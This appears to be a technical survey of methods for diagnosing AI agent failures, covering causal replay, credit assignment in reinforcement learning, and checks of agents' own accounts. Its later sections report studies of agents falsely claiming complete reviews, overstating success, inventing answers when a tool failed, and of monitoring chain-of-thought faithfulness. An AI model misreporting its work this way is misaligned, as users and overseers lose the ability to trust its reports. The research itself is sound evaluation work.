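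All the results in *Causal Agent Replay* come from small simulations in which the author had set the correct answer in advance. They show that the estimators work when there are few steps and the effects are large, but they are weak evidence about long runs by real agents. He and colleagues also measured the drop between tested points in real coding agents that had to find the files that needed changing. They replayed from 190 points in 38 tasks, usually with eight continuations from each point. The 1,901 continuations took 12.7 hours. Only 5.3% of the effects had p < 0.05, about what chance alone would produce, and none survived correction for multiple tests. The amount of variation in outcomes depended mainly on the task and hardly at all on the position of the step.

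He and colleagues conclude that step-level attribution is not measurable at a feasible cost. That is fair for ordinary runs with a handful of continuations, which could have revealed only very large effects. But they did not pick runs that had failed for a stable reason, where a single action can make a large difference.

### A control for second chances

A failed run may succeed after a repair simply because the agent got another try. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, collected 536 failures of three multi-agent systems on web tasks. Restarting from scratch up to three times, without any diagnosis, repaired 6.9% of them. Asking the system to reflect on its failure repaired 4.3%, and adding a critic repaired 3.7%. At least one restart succeeded by guesswork. The system still lacked the data on how often it snows in Chicago on New Year's Eve, but it answered 30%, and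 the grader accepted the answer. Chance can also make a rerun fail. When Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful runs three times each, 85 of the 162 attempts failed.

Some replay methods don't account for the chance that the agent would recover on a rerun anyway. *CausalFlow* (2026) holds a step responsible if at least one of several replacements turns the failure into a success. If the agent would recover 20% of the time anyway, five useless replacements will produce at least one success 67% of the time. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is stricter and requires two successes in three reruns. With the same agent, a useless edit would pass that test about 10% of the time.

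In the ReplayRCA benchmark, Canale and Soulis measure the second chance directly. They restore a run to the state before step t, execute a replacement action a′, and let the agent continue k times. They then do the same with the agent's original action aₜ, which serves as the control. The difference is the causal repair:

ρ̂(t, a′) = (1/k) Σⱼ Yⱼ(t, a′) − (1/k) Σⱼ Yⱼ(t, aₜ)

Here Yⱼ is 1 if continuation j succeeds and 0 if it fails.

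The agents in this benchmark work in the simulated back office of an online shop, where they compensate customers for late deliveries, handle product recalls and correct stock records. A program compares the final records with the expected ones, so the scoring needs no judge. To get stable failures, Canale and Soulis kept only runs whose agent failed at least two of three fresh attempts at the task, which left 78 runs. They then replayed the agent's own action five times at the first irreversible step of each run and discarded any run that recovered in more than one replay. The remaining 62 failures average 66 steps.

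Thirteen models read each failed run and proposed one step and one replacement action, and each proposal was tested with k = 5 continuations. Grok 4.7 had the highest causal repair, +51.3 points (95% interval 40 to 63). Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest, +32.3, but reached +47.4 with more reasoning. None of the 78 pairwise differences between models was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the results don't support a ranking. They show that one well-chosen action can repair about half of such failures, far more than restarts did on the web tasks, though the tasks and agents differ.

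When Canale and Soulis picked a step at random and repeated the agent's own action there, 27.7% of continuations succeeded, but the causal repair was −0.6. Without the control, a diagnosis that changed nothing would have scored 28 points. These continuations probably succeeded because restarting before the mistake gives the agent a new chance to avoid it, which is also why the greeting looked important.

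GPT-6.1 Sol, a strong model, fell 17.1 points, from +45.2 to +28.1, when it had to act at the last step. That is often too late, because a wrong refund has already gone out. But when models chose the last step themselves, 90% of continuations succeeded. In most of these cases, the original run had failed with one final action missing, such as an email to the customer.

Replay can repair a failure even when it has no decisive wrong action. Naagarajan and Streif could confirm such an action in only about 2% of failures on retail tasks but nearly 40% on airline tasks. Where the agent had stopped too soon, replacing that decision could still have saved some of the runs.

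### An effective repair may not be the original cause

Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that doesn't read the policy at step 5 and issues a wrong refund at step 40. Making the agent read the policy at step 5 would repair the run, as would making it issue the right refund at step 40, and the benchmark accepts either repair as valid.

A replacement may also bring in knowledge the agent never had. If a stronger model forces a $40 refund at step 6 of the kettle run, the run succeeds because the stronger model worked out the amount, which doesn't explain why the agent planned $46. Canale and Soulis limit this by allowing only one action and discarding most free text, so the diagnosing model can't send the agent a plan.

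One of their runs shows how varied the repairs can be. The agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and the only fault in the final records was a missing or incomplete email. The 13 models proposed these changes:

| Replacement | Models | Successes with it | Successes in the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different email at step 43 | 9 | 4 or 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Look up one particular order at step 34 | 2 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
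| Look up another order at step 34 | 1 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| A different refund at step 42 | 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Success often followed the lookup at step 34, even though the fault was in the email at step 43. Changing the refund did harm because the original refund had been correct. The control at step 42 also did better than the one at step 43, probably because it let the agent write the email again.

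Ma and colleagues argue from similar cases that looking for a single responsible step is often a mistake. A long session may contain several attempts at the task, each with its own error, and different edits can repair the same failure. They suggest judging a diagnosis by whether it leads to a repair. That suits a developer who wants a working agent, but preventing similar failures still requires knowing why the agent went wrong, since correcting one email, for example, doesn't change the instructions that produced it.

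A failed repair is also ambiguous, because it counts against the diagnosis only if the agent carried out the edit. In *DoVer*, between 29% and 67% of the tests on web and general-assistant tasks were inconclusive, mostly because the agents didn't do so. One browsing agent was told to jump to the bottom of an article but had no tool to do it, and scrolled down one page. After Ma and colleagues added the tool and improved the handling of PDF files, edits of this kind solved three cases that had been inconclusive.

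Choosing a good moment to intervene is also harder while the run is still in progress. Canale and Soulis had some of the models monitor the same 62 failing runs, mixed with successful ones, and replace at most one irreversible action before it happened. GPT-6.1 Sol's causal repair was 14.5 points lower than when it diagnosed the finished runs. It tended to step in early and make the agent read something, so the agent could still make the same mistake later.

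### How much five continuations can show

With x successes in k continuations and p = x/k, the 95% Wilson interval for the true success rate is

( p + z²/2k ± z √( p(1 − p)/k + z²/4k² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/k ), where z = 1.96

For k = 5 it gives:

| Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0% to 43% |
| 1 of 5 | 4% to 62% |
| 2 of 5 | 12% to 77% |
| 3 of 5 | 23% to 88% |
| 4 of 5 | 38% to 96% |
| 5 of 5 | 57% to 100% |

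If the three-step run fails all five times after step 3 is redrawn, the true success rate could still be 43%. It takes 59 failures in a row to be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%.

Comparing two rates is even harder. By Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, the difference between 5 of 5 and 1 of 5 is barely significant (p = 0.048), and the difference between 3 of 5 and 0 of 5 is not significant (p = 0.17). So in the late-delivery run, the evidence for the better email is borderline and the evidence for the order lookup is weak. For rates near 50%, the margin of error on the difference is roughly 1.96 × √(0.5/k), where k is the number of continuations on each side. The margin is 62 percentage points with five continuations on each side, 31 with 20, and 10 with about 200.

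Five continuations were enough for ReplayRCA because each model's score is an average over 62 failures. Using only one of the five would have changed a model's score by 3.2 points on average. Canale and Soulis estimate that detecting a 10-point difference between two models would take about 84 failures, so adding failed runs improves a benchmark more than adding continuations. A developer with only one failed run has to rely on the continuations.

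Testing many steps creates further false alarms. If a developer compares the original and the redrawn action at all 66 steps of a run and none of them matters, about three will still appear significant at the 5% level by chance. Picking the latest of those would give an answer that looks precise but reflects only chance.

### Restoring the world as well as the conversation

Canale and Soulis restore a run by rerunning all its earlier actions in their simulator and checking that every result matches the record byte for byte. Luan and colleagues restart the system and feed it the recorded outputs of the model and the tools until it reaches step t, stopping if any request differs from the record. This method works with systems that have no simulator, but it doesn't undo what the tools did the first time.

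In the kettle case, the customer already has the $46. A replay against the shop's live database would start with the order already refunded, and each new continuation might send more money. The developer needs a copy of the database from before the step, and stand-ins for the payment and email systems. *Causal Agent Replay* uses only imitation tools and does not cover real side effects.

Websites are difficult to restore. In one of Luan and colleagues' runs, Wikipedia's interface returned a normal response the first time but a "too many requests" error during replay. Even when every earlier event was restored exactly, the same failure recurred in only 80.8% of replays, compared with 68.0% of complete restarts. Most of these replays restored two or three events, and their advantage over a restart was about 10 percentage points. The advantage grew to 26 points when replays restored nine or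 more events.

An ordinary transcript may not contain enough information to restore a run. Ma et al. couldn't use the published failure logs of Who&When because these contained only the agents' messages, so they ran the tasks again and saved the full state at each step. He et al. also note that some scaffolds drop or summarise old messages when the context gets too long. The developer then has to save the shortened version, since that is what the model received.

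Models often produce different outputs from the same input, even at temperature zero, which should always select the most likely next token. Mahale cites a test by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 requests with the same prompt produced 80 different outputs, all identical for the first 102 tokens. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that a server processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the server adds numbers and therefore how it rounds them. People who run their own models can use software that prevents this.

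Replay takes the earlier steps from the record and samples the later ones, so it doesn't require identical outputs unless it uses shared random numbers. Without shared random numbers, the larger danger is that a provider updates a hosted model between the recording and the replay, so that a different agent continues the run. Running the control at the same time as the replay keeps the comparison fair, but the result then describes the new model.

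Compute usually limits how much of a run a developer can test. The ReplayRCA study used 66,074 model calls and 963 million tokens. Redrawing every step of a 66-step run with 50 continuations each would take 3,300 continuations, while testing three suspected steps with 50 continuations and 50 controls each takes 300. It is therefore worth reading the transcript first to choose which steps to test, even though judges often name the wrong step. Luan and colleagues repaired 20.2% of their failures by intervening once at a point that rules and a judge had flagged as suspicious, and 3.7% by intervening once at a random point. The interventions at suspicious points also came with tailored repair instructions, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the choice of step.

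## Assigning credit within a successful run

A successful run is harder to explain than a failed one, which a developer can replay to look for a change that rescues it. One uncorrected error can make a refund fail, but a correct refund requires the agent to find the right order, read the policy, work out the amount and send the money. A mistake at any of these steps could have spoiled the refund, so no single step accounts for the success. The run may also include steps that achieved nothing, such as opening the customer's profile, and steps that duplicated each other. If a developer removes a step that supplied the answer, the result may not change, because another step supplied it too.

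### Necessary, sufficient and redundant steps

The usual measure of a step's contribution compares the run with and without it. Liu and Li (2026), in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, a survey, write it as

ΔU(e) = U(τ) − U(τ[e → ∅])

where U is the success of run τ and the second term is its success after somebody deletes event e and replays the rest. This measures only whether the step was necessary. A successful run calls for four terms:

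- A step is necessary if the run fails without it, even with every other step in place.
- A set of steps is sufficient if the run succeeds with only those steps.
- A step is redundant if removing it alone changes nothing, but it would matter if some other step were missing.
- A step is idle if it makes no difference whichever other steps are present.

With a real agent these are matters of degree, since removing a step may lower the success rate from 90% to 60%.

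Suppose the support agent checks the kettle's price twice, first in the order record and then in the invoice. Both show $40, and either is enough. If both lookups are deleted, the agent guesses and gets the refund wrong. Deleting only one changes nothing, because the agent can still get the price from the other. Deleting one lookup at a time therefore assigns no credit to either. The same thing happens when a scaffold has two equally good search tools.

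The Shapley value averages each lookup's contribution over the two possible orders. Whichever lookup comes first adds 1 to the success rate and the other adds 0, so each gets ½. That division is reasonable, but each lookup would also get ½ if the agent needed both.

| | Either lookup is enough | The agent needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate without the order lookup | 100% | 0% |
| Success rate without the invoice | 100% | 0% |
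| Success rate without either | 0% | 0% |
| Shapley value of each | ½ | ½ |

Liu and Li describe Shapley values as a way to detect both redundancy and synergy among events, but here the developer also needs to delete the events one at a time and together to distinguish redundancy from synergy.

Testing every pair of steps in a 66-step run would take 2,145 deletions, each replayed many times. Removing steps one at a time, and restoring a step only if the success rate drops without it, takes just 66 tests and leaves a small set of steps that is sufficient. The set depends on the order of removal. Of the order lookup and the invoice, for example, whichever is tested first is removed and the other stays. Small losses can also add up unnoticed, since ten removals that each lower the success rate by 3 points would lower it by 30 together, so the developer should finish by comparing the reduced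 run with the full one.

### Documents that redirect a search

*Bridge Evidence*, from July 2026, used single deletion to test whether the documents a search agent needs are the ones that look relevant. The agent used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, and could search Wikipedia up to four times per question, reading up to ten passages each time. The study used a sample of 1,000 HotpotQA questions. After dropping 74 runs that ended in a single turn, it made 23,322 deletions, one for each passage the agent read.

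They scored each deletion by its effect on the final answer, on how well the agent's next query found the supporting passages, and on the number of turns. They rescaled each effect to a 0–1 range and added the three. A deletion that changes nothing scores 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.4, so a passage counts as helpful if deleting it scores above 1.4. The last term is 0.4 because the change in turns ranged from −2 to +3. To measure apparent relevance, they gave the same passage and question to a reader model with no history and checked whether its answer improved.

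The two measures were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.026.

| | Deleting it hurt the run | Deleting it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Passage helped the reader | 1.1% | 2.2% |
| Passage did not help the reader | 35.7% | 61.0% |

The researchers call the 35.7% bridge documents because they are useful for the search they make possible. In one example, the agent had to find the party of the sixth governor of Hawaii, who had passed bills on global warming. It found a passage that named Linda Lingle but didn't give her party, then used her name in its next query and found the answer. Across all the runs, people, places and other entities that distinguished relevant passages from irrelevant ones appeared in the next query 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for entities found only in irrelevant passages.

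The 35.7% figure is less informative than it seems. Only 3.3% of passages helped the reader, so nearly every passage that mattered to the agent was bound to count as a bridge. The researchers acknowledge this and calculate that two unrelated measures would give 35.6%. When they replaced the reader with the search system's relevance scores, the share was 27.2%, but they had to exclude the 59% of cases in which two such scores disagreed.

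A bigger doubt is how many of these passages really helped. On average, deleting a passage improved the final answer by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 and added 0.13 turns. Any change to what the agent reads can send it down a different path, and some of those paths will be worse by chance. The researchers replayed each deletion only once and had no control with a harmless edit. Chance effects would also explain why passages with high relevance scores were helpful about as often (36.7%) as those with low scores (37.3%). The Lingle passage is a convincing case, but the study doesn't show how common such cases are. Entities from bridge documents were no more likely than others to appear in the next query, although the researchers used a stricter cutoff for that comparison.

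Deleting one passage at a time also misses redundant passages here. If two passages both name Lingle, deleting either one may change nothing, and both may end up among the 61% that look useless on every measure.

### One score for every step

Training an agent raises the same problem on a much larger scale. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes the actions that earned a reward more likely. This requires deciding how much of the reward belongs to each action, which researchers call credit assignment.

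A popular method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) avoids the question by scoring whole runs. The model attempts the same task N times, and run i receives the advantage

A(τᵢ) = (R(τᵢ) − mean) / standard deviation

where R is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the mean and standard deviation come from the N runs. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, used groups of eight. With four successes, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation (dividing by N) is also 0.5, so each successful run gets (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1 and each failed run gets −1. Training applies that number to every step. If the support agent opens the customer's profile for no reason and then issues the right refund, opening the profile gets +1, exactly like the order lookup.

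The score also depends on the rest of the group. A single success among eight runs gets about +2.6. If all eight runs succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them, which *VeriGate* (2026) identifies as a serious problem on hard tasks. Failed runs can also contain good steps. *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (2026) compared steps from early in training and found many in failed runs that closely resembled steps in successful ones, but these all received the same negative score.

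### Whether training keeps useless habits

It seems to follow that GRPO teaches agents to repeat whatever idle steps happened to occur in winning runs. But the same steps also occur in losing runs, where they get −1. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Miscalibration of GRPO in Agentic RL*, work out the balance. Suppose the agent takes an action with probability q, and the action adds r to the risk of failure. The average run then loses qr of its success rate, while a run with the action loses r. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, the action's average advantage when taken is qr − r, and weighting this by how often the agent takes it gives

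q(qr − r) = qr(q − 1)

Training should discourage any harmful action that the agent doesn't always take. Because an idle step doesn't affect the score, training neither rewards nor punishes it on average, so the step can remain. In one group of eight runs, the agent might open a profile it doesn't need in three of the four winning runs and one of the four losing ones, and training would make the habit more likely. Another group might reverse this, but chance can still leave a finished agent with steps that never helped.

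Liu and colleagues also found that agents in ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, sometimes repeat an action pointlessly. These repetitions were more common in failed runs, so their average advantage should have been negative and training should have removed them. But when the researchers sampled ten actions at each point where an agent had repeated itself, the share of points with consistent repetition (five in ten samples) rose during training.

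They attribute the problem to similarity between training examples. Successive steps of a run have nearly the same text, so making a good action more likely at one step can also make a bad action more likely at another. They confirmed that training on a single example changed the probabilities of similar ones. The correction qr(1 − q) also weakens as a habit becomes established. With r = 0.2, it is 0.05 when the agent takes the action half the time, but only 0.018 when it does so 90% of the time. The explanation is plausible, though the calculation treats the effect of similar examples as constant, and the result assumes that the action is equally likely in runs that would otherwise succeed and runs that would otherwise fail.

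Training on outcome rewards can also remove useful steps that the grader doesn't require. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) trained search agents with GRPO on outcome rewards alone. The agents made fewer tool calls as training went on, and by the end they cited fewer web pages and satisfied fewer rubric items than before reinforcement learning. Agents trained with additional rewards for citing evidence got slightly higher outcome rewards, so at least some of the skipped steps were useful.

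These results are evidence that high-scoring agents can have bad habits, but not that scoring whole runs caused them. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, addresses that kind of question with a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. For a particular agent, a developer can test a suspected habit more directly by blocking it and rerunning the same tasks.

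### Credit for individual steps

A direct way to score steps is to measure how each one changes the chance of success. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, did this for mathematics problems. After each step of a solution, they gave the model its text so far, drew nine continuations, and took the share that reached the correct answer as the value V of that point. The credit for a step is

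A = V(after the step) − V(before the step)

If three of nine continuations succeed before a step and all nine succeed after it, the step gets a credit of 1 − 0.33 = +0.67. Most steps made little or no difference. The extra continuations made each round of training take up to twice as long for a 7-billion-parameter model, but that model matched the best result of the standard method, PPO, in about a third less time. The method requires that training can restart from any point, which is easy for a text-only solution but, as with replay, harder for an agent that changes a database.

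PPO instead trains a critic, a second network that predicts the final reward from any point in the run. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that the critic's predictions explained 70% to 90% of the variance in rewards, but that for most of training the critic was hardly better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps. For example, a critic that only recognised easy tickets could predict the support agent's success quite well, but it would give every action on a ticket the same score and so couldn't rank them.

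The same weakness appears in agents. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) reports that a critic can still predict rewards well overall while becoming less reliable at ranking actions, especially those far from the end of the run. Its method, SCALE, predicts eventual success, turns changes in that prediction over several steps into credit, and gives the credit less weight where the predictor is unreliable. SCALE improved results on five agent benchmarks with three models.

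GiGPO, a method from Feng and colleagues, compares the actions taken when several runs of the same task reach an identical state, such as the same page of search results. It needs no critic or extra runs. Each action's return is the later reward multiplied by a discount γ for every step of delay. The method subtracts the average return at that state from each action's return, optionally divides by the standard deviation, and adds the result to the whole-run score.

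In Feng and colleagues' example from WebShop, a simulated online shop, the agent in one run clicks the wrong item, goes back, clicks the right one and succeeds. In another run, it clicks "next page" from the same results and fails. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.95, and the right click comes one step before the reward and the wrong click three steps before it.

| Action from the results page | Discounted return | Return minus average |
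|---|---|---|
| Right item | 0.95 | +0.35 |
| Wrong item, corrected later | 0.86 | +0.25 |
| Next page | 0 | −0.60 |

The order is correct, but the wrong click still gets positive credit because the agent recovered from it. The comparison also assumes that two runs are comparable if they reach the same page, even if the agent learned different things on the way.

The comparison nevertheless improved training. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the success rate rose from 77.6% under GRPO to 90.2% in ALFWorld, and from 66.1% to 75.2% in WebShop. The extra calculation took about half a second in a six-minute training round. More than 65% of states in ALFWorld recurred. Far fewer might recur in a support job where every ticket and message is different, and if none did, the method would reduce to GRPO.

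Several approaches therefore learn a score for each step from past runs. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) describes AgentPRM, which scores an action by its promise and its progress towards the goal, and HCAPO, in which a language model revises the scores of steps after seeing how the run ended. A third method, iStar, compares an action's probability under a trained model with its probability under a reference model, and treats a large increase as a sign that the action is good. All three assume that actions associated with past success will be useful again. Liu and Li classify AgentPRM's and iStar's scores as proxies, which relate a step to later success without establishing that the step caused it. Learned scores also give the agent something new to exploit. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) tries to avoid this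 risk by comparing the segments of a run between milestones, but someone has to choose milestones that mark real progress.

Much of the newest work concerns how far to trust step-level credit. A step's return also depends on everything the agent does afterwards, so a good action can look bad because of a later mistake. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives a weight for each state that is roughly the share of variance in returns due to the choice of action. If later randomness dominates, the weight shrinks towards zero and the method relies on the whole-run score instead. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets the balance between step-level and whole-run credit by how unlikely the model's response was compared with others in the run. This takes almost no computation, but it assumes that surprising responses mark the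 decisions that matter. Both methods improved on their baselines in ALFWorld and WebShop.

### Why a good training signal can be a bad explanation

Training can use credit that is far too noisy to explain a single run. With nine continuations and a true success rate near 50%, each value in *VinePPO* has a standard error of about 17 percentage points, and the difference between two values has a standard error of about 24 points. With only one continuation per point, a step's credit would be −1, 0 or +1 largely by luck, but it would still give training the right direction on average. The errors cancel over thousands of runs, but a developer examining one refund can't rely on that averaging.

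Some errors in credit don't affect training, even without averaging over many runs. Adding the same amount to the credit of every action available at a point leaves the expected update unchanged, because the update depends only on the differences in credit between actions. GRPO can therefore give an idle step +1 and still train a good agent, even though +1 is wrong as a description of that step.

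Credit in training also measures something different from necessity. Suppose the support agent looks up the kettle's price in half of its attempts and guesses wrongly in the rest. In one successful run, it greets the customer, reads the price in the order record, confirms it in the invoice and sends the refund. The methods score the first three steps as follows:

| Step | Whole-run score, four successes in eight | Change in chance of success | Single deletion | Shapley value |
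|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Order lookup | +1 | +0.5 | 0 | ½ |
| Invoice check | +1 | 0 | 0 | ½ |

Measuring the change in the chance of success gives all the credit to whichever lookup came first. This helps training because it encourages the agent to look up the price, but it doesn't show that the invoice would have been enough.

The credit also changes as the agent learns. Once training has taught the agent to look up the price every time, the chance of success is already 100% before the lookup, so the lookup's credit falls to zero even though the refund depends on it as much as before. A developer who used these scores to shorten the finished agent's runs could cut the step that training had reinforced most. Large jumps in the estimated chance of success are still a good guide to which steps to test first, but the developer should also test steps the agent never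 skips, by removing each one both on its own and together with its likely backups.

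## Comparing the agent's own account with its record

Testing the steps of a run takes many replays, while the agent can describe what it did with little extra computation. The invented support agent can give three accounts of the kettle refund. In its final report, it tells the customer that it checked the policy and the order and refunded $40. In its reasoning trace, written before each action, it may note that the policy excludes delivery. If the developer later asks why it chose $40, it writes an explanation. These accounts can be wrong about different things, so they need different checks.

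| Account | What it can get wrong | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Final report | What the agent did and what that achieved | Compare each claim with the tool calls, their results and the final state |
| Reasoning before an action | What led to the action | Change the supposed influence, rerun, and see whether the action changes and the reasoning mentions why |
| Explanation requested afterwards | Both | Check the facts against the record and the causes by replay |

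### Files the agent never opened

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduced OverclaimBench, which compares agents' final reports with their tool calls. In its five scenarios, an agent reviews 100 to 519 files, such as the code of a billing service or a software team's backlog, and writes a one-page brief. The prompt includes an instruction to say how the agent scoped the review. The files fit within the models' context windows, so an agent can read them all.

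A file counted as opened if the agent saw at least one line that appears in no other file. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, then received the report and the lists of opened and unopened files. It classified the report as falsely claiming a full review, admitting that some files were unopened, or not mentioning them.

Twelve models completed 1,140 runs, and in 774 of these (67.9%) the agent left at least one file unopened. The agent claimed its review was complete in 52.8% of those 774 runs, didn't mention the gap in 27.5% and admitted it in 19.6%. The table shows five of the models.

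| Model | Incomplete reviews | Claimed a full review | Did not mention the gap | Admitted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 of 100 | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 52% | 13% | 35% |

Grok rarely made a false claim but usually did not mention the gap. It therefore looks like the most honest of the five if only explicit claims count, but Opus 5 looks the most honest if omissions count too.

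Each scenario also contained between one and four planted defects. Runs that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for runs that opened every file. The false claim probably doesn't cause the misses, because runs that admitted a gap missed even more (76.8%). Agents reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had fully read and only 1.8% of the others, so most misses came from not reading the evidence. A false claim still harms users because it takes away their reason to check.

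In a further 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents, which are helper agents that take on part of the work. Requiring them cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600, but the share of incomplete reviews that hid the gap rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Smyth and colleagues conclude that subagents do not improve honesty. But the total number of misleading reviews fell from about 276 to 183, so users were less likely to receive one. The two percentages also come from different sets of runs, and the main agent may not have known that a subagent had skipped a file.

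An agent can also open a file without reading all of it. In 17.8% of the runs where the agent opened every file, it read less than half of the lines. Smyth and colleagues also gave a model a single faulty proof to approve. In the runs where the model approved the proof, it had restated the faulty step in its correct form and reported that every step was justified, although the faulty step was the only one without a justification. Checking which files the agent opened would not reveal this error.

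### False reports in ordinary use

In Zhang's study of 8,600 real coding sessions for Transluce, the judge found that agents severely overstated their success in 1.8% of the public sessions and overstated it to some degree in 34.7%. In Transluce's own sessions, the figures were 0.1% and 5.7%. Across both collections, about 1% of sessions were severe cases.

The rubric applies when a user who read only the agent's messages would think the work was more complete or better verified than the record supports, and the agent could easily have given an accurate report. A false claim still counts if the agent later corrects it. A case is severe if the behaviour is blatant or has serious consequences. In a severe case Zhang describes, an agent was supposed to interview the user about a design. The question tool was broken and returned sixteen empty answers, but the agent made up a decision for each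 and saved them in a file for other agents to follow. In a milder case, an agent listed a menu link as "verified working" although the page was behind a login and the agent had never seen it.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from the same public collection against the records. They found that 37.2% contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence. This is close to Zhang's 34.7%, though Zhang's figure is a share of whole sessions, not reports. The error rates of Yang and colleagues' automatic detector imply that about a fifth of individual claims were unfaithful.

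They also sorted 339 claims that the agent admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. The table applies their four categories to the invented support agent. The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to several categories.

| Category | Share | Example from the support agent | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | "Your refund is complete", when the payment is still waiting for approval | The state of the payment |
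| Misreported observation | 13.3% | "I checked all three orders", after opening two | The list of tool calls |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | "Your card has expired", when the tool returned only "error" | Results that would distinguish the possible causes |
| Evidence from the wrong place | 8.3% | A real refund, but on another order | The order number in the refund call |

These shares leave out errors that no user noticed. Many false claims also appeared alongside real work. One agent merged the requested changes and passed 225 tests, but pushed the result to the wrong branch and reported "Done". A judge model that gives credit for passing tests and a confident tone would probably accept such a report.

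Checking each claim separately works better than simply asking a model to find unfaithful claims. The detector, built on GPT-6 Astra, lists the claims in a report and compares each with the record, using the four categories as a guide. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its flags were correct. When Yang and colleagues simply asked the same model, it found 60%, and 79% of its flags were correct.

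### Why a test and ordinary use give different rates

Much of the difference between the rates at which agents mislead users on OverclaimBench (four in five) and in real work (one in fifty) comes from what the studies count. The OverclaimBench rate is a share of incomplete reviews. Of all its runs, 54.6% were misleading and 35.9% contained an explicit false claim. The real-work rate covers only severe cases, and about a third of the public sessions contained some overstatement.

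The tasks differ too. Smyth and colleagues chose large, tedious collections of files partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. An agent asked to repair one function has less to skip. OverclaimBench also specifies which files the agent should open, so it can detect silent omissions. Zhang found such omissions hard to judge in real sessions, where nobody had written down everything the agent was supposed to do.

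The models also differed. About 78% of the public sessions that Zhang checked for overstatement used Claude Opus 4.6, which was not in OverclaimBench. Users and their tasks probably matter too, since the same judge found overstatement six times as often in the public sessions as in Transluce's own sessions. A designed test is therefore better for comparing models on identical work, and real sessions for estimating how many incidents to expect. Neither rate applies to a refund agent, so its developer would have to check its reports on refund tickets.

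### Explanations requested afterwards

When a user challenges a report, the agent has to explain itself. In one case from Yang and colleagues, an agent said its change would ensure that some database tables existed, but the user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent then reread its code and found that the code was discarding every database command because each began with a comment. That explanation was useful because it came from a new inspection of the code and anyone could confirm it.

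Yang and colleagues included only cases in which the agent admitted the problem, so these cases don't show that agents usually tell the truth when challenged. Dealing with a problem took the user an average of 4.3 more messages. A confident explanation can also be wrong about causes. One agent blamed silent audio on a particular component, although nothing it had observed showed that the fault was there rather than elsewhere in the playback system.

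An accusing question may also lead an agent to confess to something it didn't do. The developer can test for this by asking the same question after correct runs. If the support agent opened the policy but still apologises for skipping it, its apologies in other runs are poor evidence that it skipped the policy.

An explanation of a past run is new text, which the model usually writes from the same transcript that a judge could read. Unless the model has some other access to what produced its earlier action, its explanation deserves no more trust than a judge's.

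### Testing whether the reasoning reveals an influence

To test whether reasoning is faithful, researchers add an influence, confirm that it changes the agent's behaviour, and check whether the reasoning mentions it. Suppose the developer adds a line to the order record saying that most refunds this week were $46. The support agent refunds $46 in 20 of 100 runs without the line and in 60 of 100 with it, so the line changed the outcome of at least 40 runs. In 30 of the 60 runs, a judge finds that the agent's reasoning cites the line as a reason.

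Dividing 30 by 60 would be unfair to the agent, because some of those refunds would have been $46 anyway. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) corrects for this with the score

min( P(Z = 1 | X = 1, Y = 1) / R, 1 )

where X is 1 if the influence is present, Y is 1 if the run has the outcome in question, and Z is 1 if the judge attributes that outcome to the influence. R is the smallest share of those outcomes that the influence must have caused. Here R is 40/60, so the score is (30/60) / (40/60) = 0.75.

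The score is optimistic, because nobody knows which 40 runs the line changed. If 20 of the judge's 30 runs would have ended at $46 anyway, the judge identified only 10 of the 40, or 25%. The true figure could be anywhere from 25% to 75%, assuming the line never stopped the agent from refunding $46. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) derives upper and lower bounds for this kind of measurement. A judge that flagged every run would also score 1, so the developer needs to count how often the judge flags runs without the influence.

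This is one of three kinds of test that Guan and colleagues proposed in 2025, as *Learning to Be Monitored* describes them:

- Intervention tests ask whether a judge can find evidence that an added influence affected the behaviour.
- Process tests ask whether the reasoning behind a correct answer contains a valid route to it.
- Outcome-property tests ask whether a judge can detect a property that researchers have established independently, such as cheating on an impossible coding task.

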